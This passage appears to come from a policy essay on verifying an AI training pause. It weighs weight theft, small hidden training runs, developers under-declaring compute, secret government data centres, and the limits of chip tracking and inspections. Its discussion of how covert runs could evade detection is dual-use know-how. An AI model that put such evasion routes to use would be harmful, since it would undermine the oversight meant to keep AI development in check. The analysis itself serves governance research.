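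Stealing the weights would remove the delay. Companies can reduce this risk with better security, but given METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI, it would be unwise to assume that the strongest weights are safe from a capable government. Their size gives some protection against smaller groups. By the earlier estimate, Claude Fable's weights take up about 6,000 GB, nearly five times the memory that MIRI would allow on an unregistered site. A thief with money could still spread the model across several sites. A group that couldn't steal the weights could train an open model on the closed model's answers, as long as the company kept selling access.

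### Slowing the improvement of training methods

Restrictions on research could slow the rate at which hidden chips become more useful. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, then in five years 33 H100s could do what takes about 8,000 today. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that methods would improve by 50 per cent a year under MIRI's treaty, in which case the same 33 chips would do the work of about 250. The site would still be too small for satellites to detect, but having the computing power of 250 H100s is much better than having that of 8,000.

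The 50 per cent figure is an assumption based on discussions with the people who drafted the treaty, and nobody has tested whether a research ban could achieve it. Open-weight models make that less likely, because a secret group could download one and use it as a researcher, much as Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Open models only a few months behind the frontier can probably do similar work already.

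Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could regularly lower compute thresholds as methods improve. Lower thresholds help with developers who obey the rules or work at monitored sites, but they don't make a hidden run easier to find.

Consumer hardware could eventually become a problem too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. If the number of devices scales with the size of the run, a run a thousand times smaller would still need several hundred thousand devices. For now, a few servers of AI chips are much easier to hide than that many devices.

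### Secret small runs and large developers

A large developer that broke the rules inside its monitored sites could do far more than a small hidden group. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article from May 2026, estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the checks missed 1 per cent of that, OpenAI could use 17,000 H100-equivalents for undeclared training.

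| | Small hidden site | Large developer using 1 per cent of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 33 H100s | 17,000 H100-equivalents |
| Runs of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days | 1 | About 520 |
| Starting model | Best open-weight model | Best internal model |
| Methods and RL environments | Mostly published ones | The company's own |
| Likely source of discovery | A tip or a suspicious purchase | Inspectors, records or employees |

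If the developer used all 520 runs on one model that had already had 10^25 FLOP of RL, the model would gain about 4 points by the rough formula. The developer would be improving the best model in the world, while the hidden group would gain perhaps a third of a point on a model several months behind. The hidden group is much less likely to be caught, but its run does much less to advance the frontier. If the main purpose of a pause is to prevent superintelligence, verifiers should spend most of their effort on the large developers.

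The biggest threat outside monitored sites is a government with a large secret data centre. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. A government might also be able to steal frontier weights and keep its employees quiet. Chip tracking is probably the best defence, because 100,000 missing chips are much easier to notice than 33.

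The priorities change if the main fear is that someone will use AI to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. One small fine-tuning run could then be enough, and the group wouldn't need the best model. Once suitable weights are public, a limit on fine-tuning gives little protection against this. Preventing their release would protect people better, so before publishing a model's weights, developers would have to test what people could fine-tune it to do.
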